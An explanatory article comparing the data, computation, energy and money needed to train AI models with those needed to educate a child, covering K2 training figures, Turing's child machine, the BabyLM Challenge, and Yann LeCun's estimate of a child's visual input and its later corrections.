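# Comparing the Cost of Training AI with the Cost of Educating a Person

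## Training a model and educating a person: the terms of the comparison

Training an AI system takes data, computing, electricity, money and time. So does bringing up a human being, and since either process can produce a learner that holds a conversation or writes a computer program, people often compare the two. Cognitive scientists do so to find out what is special about human learning, and forecasters to guess when machines will match people. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has used the comparison to defend AI's energy use, remarking that training a human takes a lot of energy too. Some people conclude that AI takes few resources to train, that it learns badly, that human-level AI is near, or that it is far off. People who reach opposite conclusions often accept the same facts but have counted different things.

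*The New Associationism* (2026), a paper on the lessons of deep learning, defines learning as any computational process that uses input data to improve performance. This covers both a toddler picking up Portuguese and a model training on data from the web in a data centre. The definition doesn't specify how much data is used, how much performance improves, or at what task, and these are the points in dispute.

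### How developers build a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Writers often liken a parameter to a synapse, a junction between nerve cells in the brain. Developers set the parameters in a *training run*, in which a program adjusts them bit by bit to fit data. They measure the size of a run in *FLOP*, the number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, that it performs. FLOP per second measures a computer's speed.

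Few developers publish the details of how they train their models. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi did so with *K2-Horizon* (2026), releasing six models together with their data, code and training logs. The largest has about 375 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each *token*. A token is the unit of text a language model reads. It is a word or part of a word, and on average it is somewhat shorter than an English word.

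*Pretraining* is the first and broadest stage, and it takes most of the computation. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The K2 Team trained its largest model this way on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages. About 10 trillion tokens of the team's pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that software generated them. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six FLOP per token for each parameter in use, two for the prediction and four for the adjustment, so this run took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

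Repeating a run of that size with different settings would be prohibitively expensive, so the K2 Team made its main choices beforehand by extrapolating from small models. The best-known tool for this is the *scaling law*, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data.

The team then continued the same exercise on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, including much longer documents. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), frontier models in general now go through an intermediate stage like this.

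The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and reward instead of by predicting existing data. The K2 Team let its model act in an environment such as a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user. A checking program scored the outcome, and the training software adjusted the parameters to favour what had worked. An attempt can be long; *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes training in which each one spans many turns and the model uses tools. The K2 Team trained five versions separately, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then merged their parameters into a single model. The merge took a few minutes and kept most of what each version had gained. A school cannot combine what five graduates have learned in this way. A final round of training on demonstrations dealt with the remaining gaps.

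Running the finished model to get an answer is called *inference*. The parameters normally stay fixed after training. The largest K2 model is a 758-gigabyte file that anyone can copy, and a company can serve many people at once by running as many copies as it has computers for. A model can still learn something new from its input, such as the rules of an unfamiliar card game, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. The model does not keep what it learns this way for the next conversation unless another program stores it and supplies it again, whereas a person who learns a card game usually still knows it the next day.

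### Consumption, skill and breadth

Comparisons tend to run together how much a learner consumed, how well it performs at the end, and how wide its abilities are.

*Sample efficiency* is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and *compute efficiency* is how little computation it needs. A claim that machines "learn inefficiently" could refer to either. The two measures can differ even between similar models. The K2 Team trained two of its mid-sized models on the same 22 trillion tokens. One uses all of its 32 billion parameters on every token, while the other has 36 billion and uses fewer than 5 billion at a time. The sparser model matched the other or came within a few points of it on every benchmark, so their sample efficiency was about the same, but it needed only roughly a seventh of the computation.

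*Generality* is the range of different and unfamiliar tasks a learner can handle, as distinct from its skill at any one of them. A chess program that can beat every human player may be unable to play draughts. Less extreme cases are more common. Among five open models of about the same date, the largest K2 model scored highest on a test of tool use, but expert-level science remained its main weakness. After merging their five versions of the model, its developers also found that it had trouble with unfamiliar formats for connecting a model to its tools. Comparing a single test score with a single cost figure hides such gaps. Some researchers would define intelligence by efficiency in gaining skill instead of by the final score. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), this shifts attention from the results of training to the process.

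### Four questions for any comparison

A comparison between the cost of training a model and the cost of educating a person depends on what is counted, what starting point is used, what level of skill is to be reached, and how many copies or uses the cost is spread over.

An invented case shows how much the comparison depends on the answers. A wildlife trust wants to sort photographs of birds into fifty species. It can send a volunteer on a course for $1,000, which takes three weeks, or pay $10,000 to adapt an existing image model, which takes two days. Either way, 90% of the photographs will be sorted correctly. Each row of the table after the first changes only one of the four answers.

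| Answer changed | Person | Model | Cheaper or quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (money, from the start of the course, 90% correct, one site) | $1,000 | $10,000 | Person |
| Count days instead of money | 21 days | 2 days | Model |
| Start from birth, and from the model's first training run | $251,000 | $60,000 | Model |
| Require 98% correct | $40,000 | $20,000 | Model |
| Equip 100 sites, at $10 for each copy of the model | $100,000 | $11,000 | Model |

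Every row is correct, but the prices are made up, and with other prices the reversals would run the other way. A trust with one site and no hurry should send the volunteer. The row that starts from birth looks the strangest because nobody raises a child to sort birds, but charging the bird project for all of a model's general training is just as odd.

Token counts are not directly comparable between models. The smallest K2 model has a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens and the others have about 250,000, so the same page of text comes to more tokens for the small model. The totals also depend on what one chooses to include. The K2 Team's chart of training time leaves out data preparation, trial experiments and waiting for machines, just as a count of classroom hours leaves out homework and everything the child's parents did.

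A learner's *prior* is whatever it already assumes or knows before it meets the data being counted. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) proves, within a formal model of prediction, that such knowledge makes up for scarce data and loses its value once data are abundant. A comparison based on a few examples is therefore the most likely to mistake prior knowledge for fast learning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* describes two versions of one model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, that received identical final training on demonstrations, though one had first been trained on an extra 500 billion tokens. That version solved 64.5% of the problems in a software repair test, and the other solved 60.7%. Someone who counted only the final training would call the first version the better learner. Some researchers therefore want two learners to have equal prior knowledge and equal hardware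 before comparing them, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence*. Nobody can arrange that for an infant and a data centre, so the practical course is to state where the count begins.

A score on a test of skill depends on the test conditions as well as on the learner. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), drawing on the work of the researcher Andrew Lampinen, notes that human participants in an experiment often get instructions and practice trials, while models get neither. The same work distinguishes competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what a learner manages on a particular occasion. A model that has only been pretrained may fail a psychological test because it cannot answer in the required format, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. The psychologist Chaz Firestone has proposed "species-fair" comparisons as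 a remedy, which *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (2026) summarizes as putting human-like limits on machines, putting machine-like limits on people, and fitting the task to each. However, a machine tested under human-like limits is no longer the machine that people actually use.

**Copies and uses.** *Amortisation* means spreading a one-off cost over all the uses or copies it pays for. If training costs T, the learner does N jobs and each job costs a further c, then the cost per job is

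T / N + c.

For a model, N can run into the billions, at which point the first term is close to zero and nearly all the remaining cost is inference. A person's N is limited to what fits into one working life, and the next person has to be educated from the start. In the bird example, the model becomes cheaper at the eleventh site. This is also why the same training run can look extravagant compared with the cost of educating one student and trivial compared with the cost of a national school system.

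### Turing's child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, compared machines with educated people before any machine could learn much. In his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine* (1947), he asked for "fair play" for machines in tests of intelligence. He pointed out that a human mathematician has always had extensive training, so testers should not expect a machine to work out everything for itself. Estrada (2018), in *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots*, reads the passage as an objection to the double standard of forgiving a mathematician's blunders but not a machine's. In the report *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), Turing wrote that it would be unfair to match a machine "straight from the factory" against a university graduate with twenty years of human contact.

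Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, estimated the labour needed to program a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He guessed that 10⁹ binary digits of storage would be enough, half of what he reckoned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to hold. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so he thought sixty people working at that rate might finish in fifty years. Those 3,000 years of labour would produce 1.1 × 10⁹ digits if everyone worked every day and, as Turing specified, no work was thrown away. The largest K2 model takes up 758 gigabytes, or about 6 × 10¹² binary digits, six thousand times his storage estimate.

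Programming an adult mind by hand would take that much work, and Turing wanted a quicker way. He divided the making of an adult mind into its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and would therefore be easy to program. He expected the experimenter to try one child machine after another and keep the better ones, a process much like natural selection but, he hoped, faster. He assumed "as a first approximation" that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child.

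On the four questions, Turing's proposal counts teachers' work, starts from a nearly blank mind, stops at passable conversation and covers one machine. Turing gave no evidence that the mind starts out nearly blank or that a machine would need the same amount of teaching as a child, and much of the later argument is about those two assumptions.

Turing argued that if a teacher can communicate only by reward and punishment, the pupil receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem this way, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. Turing had tried something similar on paper in 1948, with a machine in which "pleasure" made tentative habits permanent and "pain" cancelled them. He turned it into a general-purpose computer, but conceded that the procedure was not much like teaching a child. He therefore proposed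 another channel through which the teacher could tell the machine things directly. Pretraining supplies a great deal of information without rewards, since every token of text corrects a prediction, but most of the text was not written by a teacher for a pupil. *Formal Raising* (2026) draws the modest lesson from Turing's plan that intelligence can result from a structured course of development, and that developers can make use of this without copying childhood literally.

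### The quantities and their units

A *lifetime anchor* is an estimate of the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. Forecasters use it to guess how much computation human-level AI would need.

| Quantity | Unit for a person | Unit for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Words heard or read | Tokens, converted to words |
| Senses | Waking hours, or bits reaching the brain | Images, hours of video, or bits |
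| Practice | Hours of play or driving | Games, or hours or miles of driving, real or simulated |
| Computing | Estimated FLOP from birth to adulthood | FLOP in the training run |
| Energy | Food energy, in kilowatt-hours | Electricity, in kilowatt-hours |
| Time | Years of upbringing, schooling and training | Days or months of training |
| Money | Cost of upbringing, schooling and training | Cost of computing, data and staff |

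## Words heard by a child and words read by a model

Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University, told *MIT Technology Review* that toddlers begin to speak in understandable sentences after taking in about 10 to 30 million words (Wilkins, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, August 2026). He said of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, "If you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, you get a nonsense generator." Current models write fluently, but their developers train them on trillions of words. The size of the gap depends on which child and which model are compared.

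### How many words a child hears

Researchers estimate how many words children hear by recording the speech around a sample of them and extrapolating. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, rely on a 2017 study by Gilkerson and colleagues, which estimated 2 to 7 million words a year. Over twelve years that comes to between 24 and 84 million, which Warstadt and colleagues round up to the familiar figure of 100 million words by about age 13. This figure covers all speech within earshot, including conversations between adults. Speech addressed to the child is only part of it, and its amount varies tenfold or more between cultures and social groups.

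*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives upper and lower bounds on the number of words a person hears or reads while growing up. A child in a talkative home hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five and about 200 million by twenty. Someone who also reads two or three books a week adds roughly 10 million words a year and might reach 400 million by twenty. A child who hears little speech gets about 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by age five.

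The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour and arrives at about 200 million tokens by adulthood. He doesn't show the steps, but sixteen waking hours a day for eighteen years give nearly the same number:

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words.

That is about 12 million words a year, the same as Frank's upper bound for speech and well above Gilkerson's range. Patel also treats a word as one token. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so his person would take in some 280 million tokens, a small correction in this comparison.

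These figures all measure how much language people received, which may be more than they needed. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025), an essay by a researcher who builds small language models, notes that children in cultures where adults rarely address them learn to speak at about the same rate as other children, or only slightly later. Models may also be trained on more text than they need, since a developer with 15 trillion tokens available has little reason to find out whether 5 trillion would be enough.

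### From a thousandfold to a millionfold

Frank puts the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 500 billion tokens, and that of Chinchilla, a DeepMind research model, at 1 trillion. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion in 2023. The largest K2 model, described in the previous section, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion, and Patel puts frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions.

The published ratios differ accordingly. Warstadt and colleagues give three or four orders of magnitude (1,000 to 10,000 times), Frank gives three to five (1,000 to 100,000 times), and Patel gives "close to a million fold". The ratios in the table are the token counts of some of these training sets divided by the word counts for some of these childhoods, with each token counted as a word. Converting tokens to words would lower every ratio by about a quarter.

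| Model | Tokens | Person | Words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 500 billion | Keen reader aged 20 | 400 million | 1,250 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | Child of about 13 | 100 million | 20,000 |
| Largest K2 model | 15.1 trillion | Child of about 13 | 100 million | 151,000 |
| Chinchilla | 1 trillion | Child of 5 who hears little speech | 6 million | 167,000 |
| Frontier model, high in Patel's range | 200 trillion | Patel's 18-year-old | 200 million | 1,000,000 |

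The last ratio is 800 times the first. The growth of training sets accounts for a factor of 400 and the choice of person for a factor of two. The choice of person can matter much more than that, since comparing GPT-3 with the five-year-old instead of the keen reader raises its ratio from 1,250 to about 83,000. Patel's ratio of a million also depends on the upper part of his range, because a model with 10 trillion tokens would have had only 50,000 times as much text as his 18-year-old.

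At least one published ratio contains an arithmetic error. The Transmitter's essay puts a typical training set at more than a trillion words and describes this as 1,000 times what a 13-year-old has experienced. Dividing a trillion by 100 million gives 10,000. A ratio of 1,000 would require the 13-year-old to have heard a billion words, several times Frank's upper bound.

The two totals also count different things. Much of a model's text is computer code, mathematics or writing in languages that a given child will never hear. A large part of the K2 models' text came from other software. The child's total leaves out everything that isn't language, such as what the child sees while someone is talking.

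### What "92,000 years" means

The most quoted version of the comparison appears in a Lancaster University press release, *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, which states that a human who learned language at the same rate as ChatGPT would need 92,000 years. The release gives no arithmetic, but the figure is most likely the size of GPT-3's training set divided by the number of words a child hears in a year. Dividing GPT-3's 500 billion tokens by 92,000 years gives 5.4 million a year, which falls within Gilkerson's range for what a child hears.

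If so, the figure is the time a person would take to listen to GPT-3's training data at the rate they hear words in ordinary family life. It isn't a rate of learning in the usual sense. A data centre processes that much text in weeks or months, so the machine takes far less calendar time than the person would.

Other reasonable inputs give very different answers. At Frank's upper rate of 12 million words a year, GPT-3's text would take about 42,000 years to hear. An adult reading 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would finish it in about 5,700 years. At the original rate of 5.4 million words a year, the largest K2 model's text would take 2.8 million years, although K2 is a better model than GPT-3. Because the figure rises as developers add data, it cannot by itself show how well a system learns.

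The conversion also assumes that the model needed all of its text to learn language, rather than subjects such as chemistry or Python, and that the person would keep listening at a toddler's pace for millennia and end up knowing only what the model knows. The Transmitter's essay instead keeps childhood at 13 years and raises the pace to 200 million words a day, or about 2,000 a second.

The release accompanied a review in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* by Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, with colleagues at Lancaster and elsewhere. They argue that children learn quickly because they explore, use all their senses and take part in social life, so how they learn matters more than how much they hear. The 92,000-year figure illustrates the gap but is not evidence for this explanation, because an inborn gift for language would explain a large gap equally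 well.

### The BabyLM Challenge

One way to find out how much text a model needs is to give it only as much as a child gets. In December 2022, Warstadt, Mueller and other researchers announced a competition to do this, and it has run every year since. The Strict track allows at most 100 million words of training text, and Strict-Small allows 10 million, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. The rules limit the number of words and, since 2025, repeated passes over them, but *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that they don't limit FLOP. The competition therefore measures sample efficiency but not compute efficiency.

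The organisers supply a collection of text that only roughly imitates what a child hears. In 2023, film subtitles made up 31% of it. Transcribed speech to children made up 5%, because fewer than 10 million words of such transcripts were available. The text is also divided into words, whereas an infant hears continuous sound. According to Pplware's *Esta IA aprendeu milhares de palavras apenas a ouvir um bebé*, a team at Princeton University instead trained models on sound from home recordings of children's first 1,000 days. Results were modest until the researchers had the models replay short clips. The models then learned to recognise speech sounds and eventually thousands of words.

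The main BabyLM test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of them ungrammatical, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. A second set of tests, GLUE, covers tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same. For these, entrants first *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on labelled examples of the task.

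A third test, MSGS, measures whether a model tends to follow grammatical or superficial rules. The tester fine-tunes the model on sentences that fit two rules at once, for example "contains an adjective" and "contains the word *the*", and then tests it on sentences that fit only one. A score of 1 means that the model always followed the grammatical rule, and −1 means that it always followed the superficial one. The organisers removed test items with words that rarely occur in the 10-million-word collection, so that a small vocabulary wouldn't lower a model's scores.

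Thirty-one teams submitted 162 models in 2023. ELC-BERT, built by two researchers at the University of Oslo, won both text tracks. The organisers compared the entries with Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, and with OPT-125M, a simple model they trained themselves. OPT-125M is similar in type to GPT-2. The combined score in the table also includes some extra grammar items.

| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS | Combined |
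|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| OPT-125M | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| OPT-125M | 10 million words | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

On BLiMP, a model trained on a child's quantity of text thus beat one trained on 20,000 times as much, though by only a point, and came within about three points of human performance. Its lead in the combined score comes from MSGS, and without that test Llama 2 would have finished slightly ahead. Llama 2 won by six points on GLUE, even though it had to pick up each task from its input while the BabyLM entries were fine-tuned. Some of the "nonsense" in Frank's remark about GPT-2 is due to the model's design. After 10 million words, OPT-125M, which has an ordinary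 design, was not far above guessing on grammar, while ELC-BERT got 80% of the items right with the same amount of text.

### What helped and what did not

The improvements came mostly from changes to the network and to the training exercise. GPT-BERT, which won both text tracks in 2024, builds on the same underlying design as ELC-BERT. It trains one network both to predict the next word, as GPT models do, and to fill in words hidden anywhere in the sentence. In 2023 some teams also did well by training on shorter stretches of text, or by having a small model learn from a larger one.

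The most popular idea, a *curriculum*, helped little. In this field, a curriculum orders the training text from easy to hard, like a series of school readers. Many teams tried one in 2023, and Warstadt and colleagues judged the attempts largely unsuccessful. One team systematically tested a variety of orderings and found few improvements over using no curriculum. Curricula were again the most common approach in 2025, and other methods again did better. The Transmitter's essay describes one exception, from 2024. Suchir Salhan, a doctoral student at Cambridge, and colleagues left the text in its usual order and changed which words the model had to guess, starting with nouns and verbs and adding determiners, conjunctions and adjectives later. Scores improved in several languages. The essay suggests that this may resemble a baby who hears ordinary adult talk but at first understands only a few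 kinds of word.

The 2024 rules also let entrants go over their 100 million words as often as they liked, and those who used more computation tended to score higher. For 2025 the organisers capped total exposure at ten passes, reasoning that children don't hear the same sentence dozens or hundreds of times. Ten passes over 100 million words still come to a billion words, more than anyone hears growing up.

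*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists three winners from that year. One generates text by gradually filling in masked words, one switches on only part of its network at a time, and one learned by reinforcement learning from a teacher model. Frank's three proposed explanations for children's efficiency are inherited knowledge, sensory experience and learning from people who respond to them. The third winner competed in a new interaction track, which tested the last of these. In the organisers' baseline, a small model continued a passage, a larger one corrected the continuation, and the small model trained on the correction. Some entries beat this baseline, but *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no interactive model outperformed the ones that only read text. This result is stronger evidence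 against this kind of teaching than against Frank's idea, because a language model correcting another's sentences is a poor substitute for a parent.

For the 2026 round, the organisers merged the interaction and image tracks into the text tracks and added a multilingual track, in which entrants divide 100 million words among English, Dutch and Chinese. They also cleaned their collection, which includes many children's books, after researchers found it more hateful than the training text of some larger models. Eighteen teams finished a separate Chinese competition on the same principle, described in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026). The top two models in that competition were BERT-style, which means they read a sentence in both directions, and the third was GPT-style. BERT-style designs had also won the early English rounds, so their advantage with little text probably isn't limited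 to English.

### Grammar, knowledge and conversation

BabyLM has shown that a network with no built-in grammar can learn most of the grammar in BLiMP from a child's quantity of text. This matters to linguistics because some scholars had argued that children could not learn grammar from what they hear without inborn rules. It also suggests that the 92,000 years overstates how much text a model needs to learn grammar. At 5.4 million words a year, a person would hear BabyLM's 100 million words in about 18 years, or 185 years counting each of the model's passes through the text.

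Models of this size still lack other abilities. In 2025 Charpentier and colleagues looked into replacing fine-tuning with instructions in the model's input, but gave up because these models do not reliably show in-context learning. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the Strict budget. Frank made the same point in 2023, noting that a child who has heard very little language can still learn a new board game at school from an explanation.

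World knowledge is also weak. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that an organisers' baseline and a set of dialogue models both scored near chance on EWoK, a test of common-sense knowledge that BabyLM uses. To make a BabyLM that could hold a conversation, the researchers trained their models on dialogue and then applied reinforcement learning. The best of these models scored 56% on BLiMP, against 72% for the baseline. When asked to inflect invented words, as children readily do, the models gave answers that were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with people's. They did better than the baseline at tracking which objects were in which box, scoring 36% against 28% on a test where guessing would give about 20%.

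According to DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, the MIT cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum holds that models are good at finding patterns in data but do not develop common sense or physical and social reasoning the way a baby does. The BabyLM scores fit that view but cannot settle it, because a model that has only read text has had no chance to learn from objects and people.

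### Unequal results

A frontier model and a 13-year-old don't end up with the same abilities. The model can write in dozens of languages, program and answer questions about tax law, while the child can do many things that nobody asks of a language model. An unknown share of the 15 trillion tokens covered things the child never learned. Dividing one word count by the other therefore doesn't give their relative sample efficiency, because that comparison requires both to reach the same level of skill.

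*LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) allows a fairer comparison between a model and a child. Li and colleagues filtered a large collection of educational web text down to what American primary schools teach up to the fifth grade, when pupils are ten or eleven, and trained models on the remaining 88 billion tokens, or roughly 66 billion words. Making the models larger, training them further or putting examples in the input improved their work on primary-school material but hardly helped with anything beyond it. By Gilkerson's range, an eleven-year-old has heard 22 to 77 million words, so the models were trained on about 900 to 3,000 times as many, far below the ratio of 151,000 for the largest K2 model. This is only a rough guide, because Li and colleagues were not looking for the smallest collection that would work, and a model trained on a fifth-grader's syllabus is not necessarily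 as capable as a fifth-grader.

Patel thinks the gap is real even after allowing for a model's breadth. He argues that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, yet developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each new skill. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student tries a textbook problem once or twice. An advantage of this comparison is that both learners already know a great deal. But it measures what developers choose to spend on a skill they can sell many times, and they may buy far more examples than the model needs to reach a student's level.

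## Sight and sound as training data

Counting words leaves out most of what reaches a child's senses. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that counting bytes reverses the comparison, because a four-year-old has taken in far more data through the eyes than the largest language model has from text.

### LeCun's calculation

LeCun made the argument to the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he puts the training text of a large model at 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 20 terabytes. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, lists the steps behind LeCun's figure for the child. Each eye has about a million optic nerve fibres, each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, and a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours:

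2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

That is 1,150 terabytes, about 58 times as much as the text. A person reading eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would need 170,000 years to finish the text. At LeCun's rate, the child's eyes deliver the same number of bytes in 278 hours, less than a month of waking life.

LeCun concludes that people gain most of their knowledge by observing and acting in the physical world, and that a system trained on language alone will miss that knowledge. He has since left Meta and founded AMI, a company that trains models on video, so he has both a scientific and a commercial interest in the argument.

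### Correcting the estimate

The least secure number is LeCun's 10 bytes, or 80 bits, a second for each optic nerve fibre. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch, McLean and colleagues, 2006) measured what the optic nerve carries in guinea pigs. The researchers showed films of natural scenes to the animals' retinas, 60 to 100 times each, and recorded the ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Activity that changed from one showing to the next was noise, and subtracting it left the information that each cell carried about the film. This averaged between 6 and 13 bits a second depending on the type of cell, so LeCun's figure is roughly eight times too high.

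His figure is closer to the most a fibre could carry. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) put that maximum at about 100 bits a second, for a fibre firing 50 times a second under strong stimulation. The guinea-pig cells fired fewer than ten times a second on average.

The lower figure is uncertain too. Koch and colleagues treated every cell as an independent channel, although neighbouring cells send some of the same information, and they assumed that human cells behave like a guinea pig's. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses*, a review, cites measurements ranging from about 2 bits a second in rabbits watching flashing spots to 21 in guinea pigs.

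The table extends LeCun's calculation to age 12 and changes one input at a time. Older children are awake longer, which raises the total. The second eye sees mostly the same scene as the first, so it adds perhaps a fifth more information, though that figure is a guess. Training sets have also grown, and Meta trained one of its Llama 4 models on 40 trillion tokens.

| Change | Vision to age 12 (terabytes) | Text (terabytes) | Ratio |
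|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's figures, tripled from age 4 | 3,460 | 20 | 173 |
| Longer waking days | 4,000 | 20 | 200 |
| 10 bits per fibre instead of 10 bytes | 500 | 20 | 25 |
| Second eye adds a fifth | 300 | 20 | 15 |
| 40 trillion tokens of text | 300 | 80 | 4 |
| Text reduced to its information content | 300 | 20 | 15 |

The last row estimates the information in the text rather than its storage size, because the retinal figure also measures information. A token has about four characters, and English carries only about one bit of information per character because much of it is predictable. Forty trillion tokens therefore hold about 20 terabytes of information, a quarter of their size on disk. The ratio of 15 is more consistent than the ratio of 4, which compares compressed vision with uncompressed text.

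The ratio would be about 40 against the largest K2 model's 15.1 trillion tokens, and 3 against 200 trillion, the sort of number Patel gives for frontier models. The text total also omits the images and video that developers use to train many current models.

LeCun has also lowered his own estimate of a four-year-old's visual data, to a tenth of his 2024 figure. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a 2026 talk in Paris in which he put it at about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the same as all the text on the internet. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, a set of notes that checks his earlier numbers, had already pointed out that a published estimate for the optic nerve gives about 2 megabytes a second instead of 20. Over 16,000 hours, that also comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes.

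### Raw bytes, compressed information and useful information

The ratio depends even more on where one measures the signal between eye and action. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye at 1.6 billion bits a second, and the retina compresses this signal at least tenfold before it enters the optic nerve. *The restless brain*, a review, gives a figure of a million bits a second for the optic nerve, a tenth of what one gets by scaling up the guinea-pig data, and estimates that only about 10,000 bits a second reach the layer of the visual cortex where signals from the eyes arrive. The totals below are for one eye over the same 12 years and are compared with the 20 terabytes of information in the text.

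| Where measured | Bits per second | Total to age 12 | Compared with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone cells | 1.6 billion | 40,000 terabytes | 2,000 times as much |
| Optic nerve, at most | 100 million | 2,500 terabytes | 125 times as much |
| Optic nerve, scaled from guinea pigs | 10 million | 250 terabytes | 12 times as much |
| Visual cortex, input layer | 10,000 | 250 gigabytes | 1/80 |
| Behaviour | 10 | 250 megabytes | 1/80,000 |

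The last row is the subject of Zheng and Meister's paper. A fast typist copying a manuscript produces two words a second, at five characters a word and one bit a character, which makes 10 bits a second. A champion at memorising shuffled packs of cards takes in about 18 bits a second. Other skills they surveyed, from reading to computer games, fall between about 5 and 50. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that such a rate excludes anything that doesn't change the text, such as pressing a key slightly harder or blinking between keystrokes. At 10 bits a second, someone who lived to 100 and never slept would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

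Zheng and Meister answer the objection that children also learn from things they never attend to by pointing to an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex adapted, but the change in the range of angles they saw, from 180 degrees to about 40, amounts to only log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits. Zheng and Meister accept that larger unconscious learning is possible but say nobody has made a convincing proposal for it. The experiment is a weak test of LeCun's view, though, because he is thinking of how objects fall, collide and continue to exist when hidden, which takes more than two bits to describe.

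LeCun accepts that video repeats itself, but according to Le he regards this as an advantage, since self-supervised learning needs redundancy. Self-supervised learning means training on unlabeled data by predicting one part of the data from another, which only works if the parts are related. The static on an untuned television can't be compressed, so by the usual measure it is full of information, but there is nothing to learn from it. There is also almost nothing to learn from a film of a blank wall, because it is perfectly predictable.

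Ordinary video contains both kinds of waste. LeCun says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that nobody can predict a video pixel by pixel, because the input lacks so many of the details. When a camera pans across a room, the earlier frames may suggest that another wall is coming, but they don't determine the pattern of the carpet. He wants models to discard such detail and predict only a simplified description of the scene. If he is right, a good learner discards a large share of the child's petabyte.

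Models discard much of their text as well. The largest K2 model's training text contains about 7.5 terabytes of information, and the finished model is a file a tenth of that size. In the interview, Fridman said that language is already compressed and may hold more knowledge per byte than video. LeCun replied that language only approximately describes what people perceive, and that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which could be simulated. Counting bytes can't settle their disagreement, because it doesn't measure how much of the text or the sensory data is worth learning.

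### People born blind or deafblind

People born blind are not much less intelligent than everyone else, which they would be if visual data made people intelligent. Dwarkesh Patel uses this to argue against explaining human learning by sensory data at all. He estimates that all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, and argues that blind and deaf people reach the same general intelligence without much of that data.

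LeCun's total covers sight alone. Guesses at how much hearing, touch and the sense of movement would add range from under 1% of that total to about 100%. At 1%, a blind 12-year-old would have taken in about 3 terabytes, less than a sixth of the information in the training text. Someone born both deaf and blind would have taken in even less, yet such people can learn language by touch.

Patel also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less language than hearing people. That is doubtful, because sign languages are full languages and a deaf child of signing parents sees one all day.

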